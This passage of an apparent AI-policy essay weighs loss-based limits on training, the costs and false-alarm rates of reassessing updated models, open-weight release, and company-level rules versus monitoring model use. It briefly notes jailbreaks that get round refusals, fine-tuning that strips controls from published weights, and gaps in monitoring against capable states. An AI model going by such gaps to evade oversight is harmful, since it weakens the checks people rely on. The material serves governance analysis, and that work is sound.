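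In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan welcomes the data and publishes the company's own figures, but objects to basing a limit on loss. He points out that loss describes the model after pre-training and doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. If developers agreed to limit only pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns may be more dangerous. In his most telling example, given in the Rupture Brief, GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.

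Kaplan's objection is decisive against perplexity as a reassessment trigger. In the hypothetical year, the model's success rate rises from 5% to 43% while the perplexity of its base model stays the same. Officials could at most use perplexity to decide which newly pre-trained models deserve the most attention at the start. Kaplan himself calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training.

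It is less decisive against the limit Pachocki has in mind, which would rest on perplexity "and other measurements". A cap on pre-training might still slow progress, even if developers partly avoided it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate by how much. Among open-weight reasoning models whose bases had the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). On that evidence, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply to closed models, particularly if a cap left post-training and inference compute as the only ways to improve.

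Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. If one model divides a file into 1,000 tokens and another into 1,500, and both have a total loss of 900, their averages are 0.9 and 0.6 although they predicted the file equally well. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but each company would still be measuring loss on its own private code. For a fair comparison, an outside body would have to keep a common set of unseen text and run the test itself.

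### What reassessment costs

Computing power is often the smaller part of the expense. At the AI Security Institute's average cost, four rounds of 1,000 cyber runs a year would cost about $40,000, a negligible sum for a company that can afford a frontier training run. Skilled people are scarcer. SecureBio took 18 days from first access to final report on GPT-6.2 Astra, and staff who spend that time retesting an old model can't spend it testing a new one or developing better tests. Laboratory studies with human participants take even longer, so a developer can't repeat them after every update.

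A more serious problem is that reassessment can delay updates that make a model safer. Suppose the March update also closes a way round the model's refusals. If the developer has to finish a full assessment first, attackers can keep using the old version for two or three more weeks. An exemption that let developers release urgent fixes first and assess them afterwards would help, but developers could then add new abilities to the same update and call it a fix. Grok 4.6 illustrates the difficulty, because it resisted one set of attempts to get round its refusals better than Grok 4.5 did and another set worse. Limiting the exemption to changes that pass a quick capability test, or to filters outside the weights, would make it harder to abuse.

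False alarms depend on how much testing the developer does. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30% and never changes, and the developer makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks every month. If the attempts are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 6.5 points

With 100 attempts a month, a trigger set at a rise of five points would go off by chance about 22% of the time, or two to three times a year. With 1,000 attempts, the standard error falls to about two points and the chance of a false alarm falls below 1%. At $10 an attempt, the larger monthly test costs $10,000 instead of $1,000, which is still much cheaper than two unnecessary full assessments. Real attempts at the same task aren't fully independent, so a developer would have to check the false alarm rate on its own data.

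Small companies would feel these costs most. A firm that spends $50,000 on fine-tuning a published model would almost double its bill if it had to run a $10,000 test in each of four risk areas, even before paying anyone to interpret the results. The EU set its one-third threshold high partly to spare such firms. But a small firm can also produce the largest gain in capability, as Poetiq did on ARC-AGI-2, so an exemption based on size alone would leave some large gains unassessed.

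Goemans and colleagues think a company whose product is much more capable than the model inside it is best placed to take some of the responsibility, but they admit that regulators would struggle to pick out these few companies from the many that build ordinary products. The model's developer could help by publishing what its own tests did and did not cover. A small firm could then run only the tests its changes affect, perhaps with a publicly funded tester, instead of starting again.

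The main problem with reassessing a model after its weights are published is that the assessment may find a danger nobody can remove. If the invented model were available only through its developer's service, the developer could respond to the June scaffold by adding filters, monitoring use more closely or limiting who may use the model. If its weights were public, anyone could keep running the June version, and nobody could prevent the December gain. Caparelli Piochi's declared token limit doesn't work for published weights because users set their own limits, so he asks developers to publish inference information with the weights instead.

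For open models, the safety margin at release therefore has to cover gains over the whole time people are likely to use them, not only until the next assessment. A practical compromise is to offer a model through an online service for some months, see what capabilities outsiders find, and then publish the weights. That would delay the benefits of open models, including for researchers who need the weights to study them. It would also have given the developer in the example a chance to see the June scaffold before publishing the weights.

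Retesting an open model is still worthwhile, because the results can help people other than its developer. Software companies can fix the kinds of flaws the model has learned to find. In an example from Goemans and colleagues, companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences customers request.

### Regulating companies or monitoring use

One way to depend less on triggers is to regulate the company instead of each model, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Rules would apply to a developer's organisation and how it manages risk, whichever models it runs, so nobody would have to decide whether an update had created a new model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* says this approach would also help with models that a company improves in secret, and recommends that companies disclose their current capabilities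 and near-term plans.

The main objection to company-level rules is that later gains often come from someone other than the developer. A rule for large developers wouldn't cover the company that wrote the June scaffold or the people who run published weights on their own machines. Goemans and colleagues add that licences could protect established firms from competition, and that companies may learn to produce the right documents without changing how they work. Company-level rules work best for the developer's own actions, which in the example are the March update and the price cut.

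Monitoring would target the point at which someone uses the extra capability. A cloud company could verify its customers' identities, look for dangerous content or watch for unusual amounts of inference compute. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, checking and controlling the use of models, and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, though this does not show that they would work as regulation. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove the controls that developers build into the weights.

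Large amounts of inference compute may not look suspicious either. The AI Security Institute's 50-million-token cyber runs cost about $10 each, and an ordinary coding agent can use millions of tokens on an hour's work. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest combining signals. If an automated filter detected likely misuse during a spike in compute use, the cloud company could inspect selected records, unless the activity fitted a verified customer's legitimate business.

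Privacy is the main objection to monitoring requests to AI models. Records of requests may contain ordinary people's medical questions, legal problems and unpublished work, while records of training runs contain little about them. Ansari notes that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable, even with methods that hide most of the content from the people checking it.
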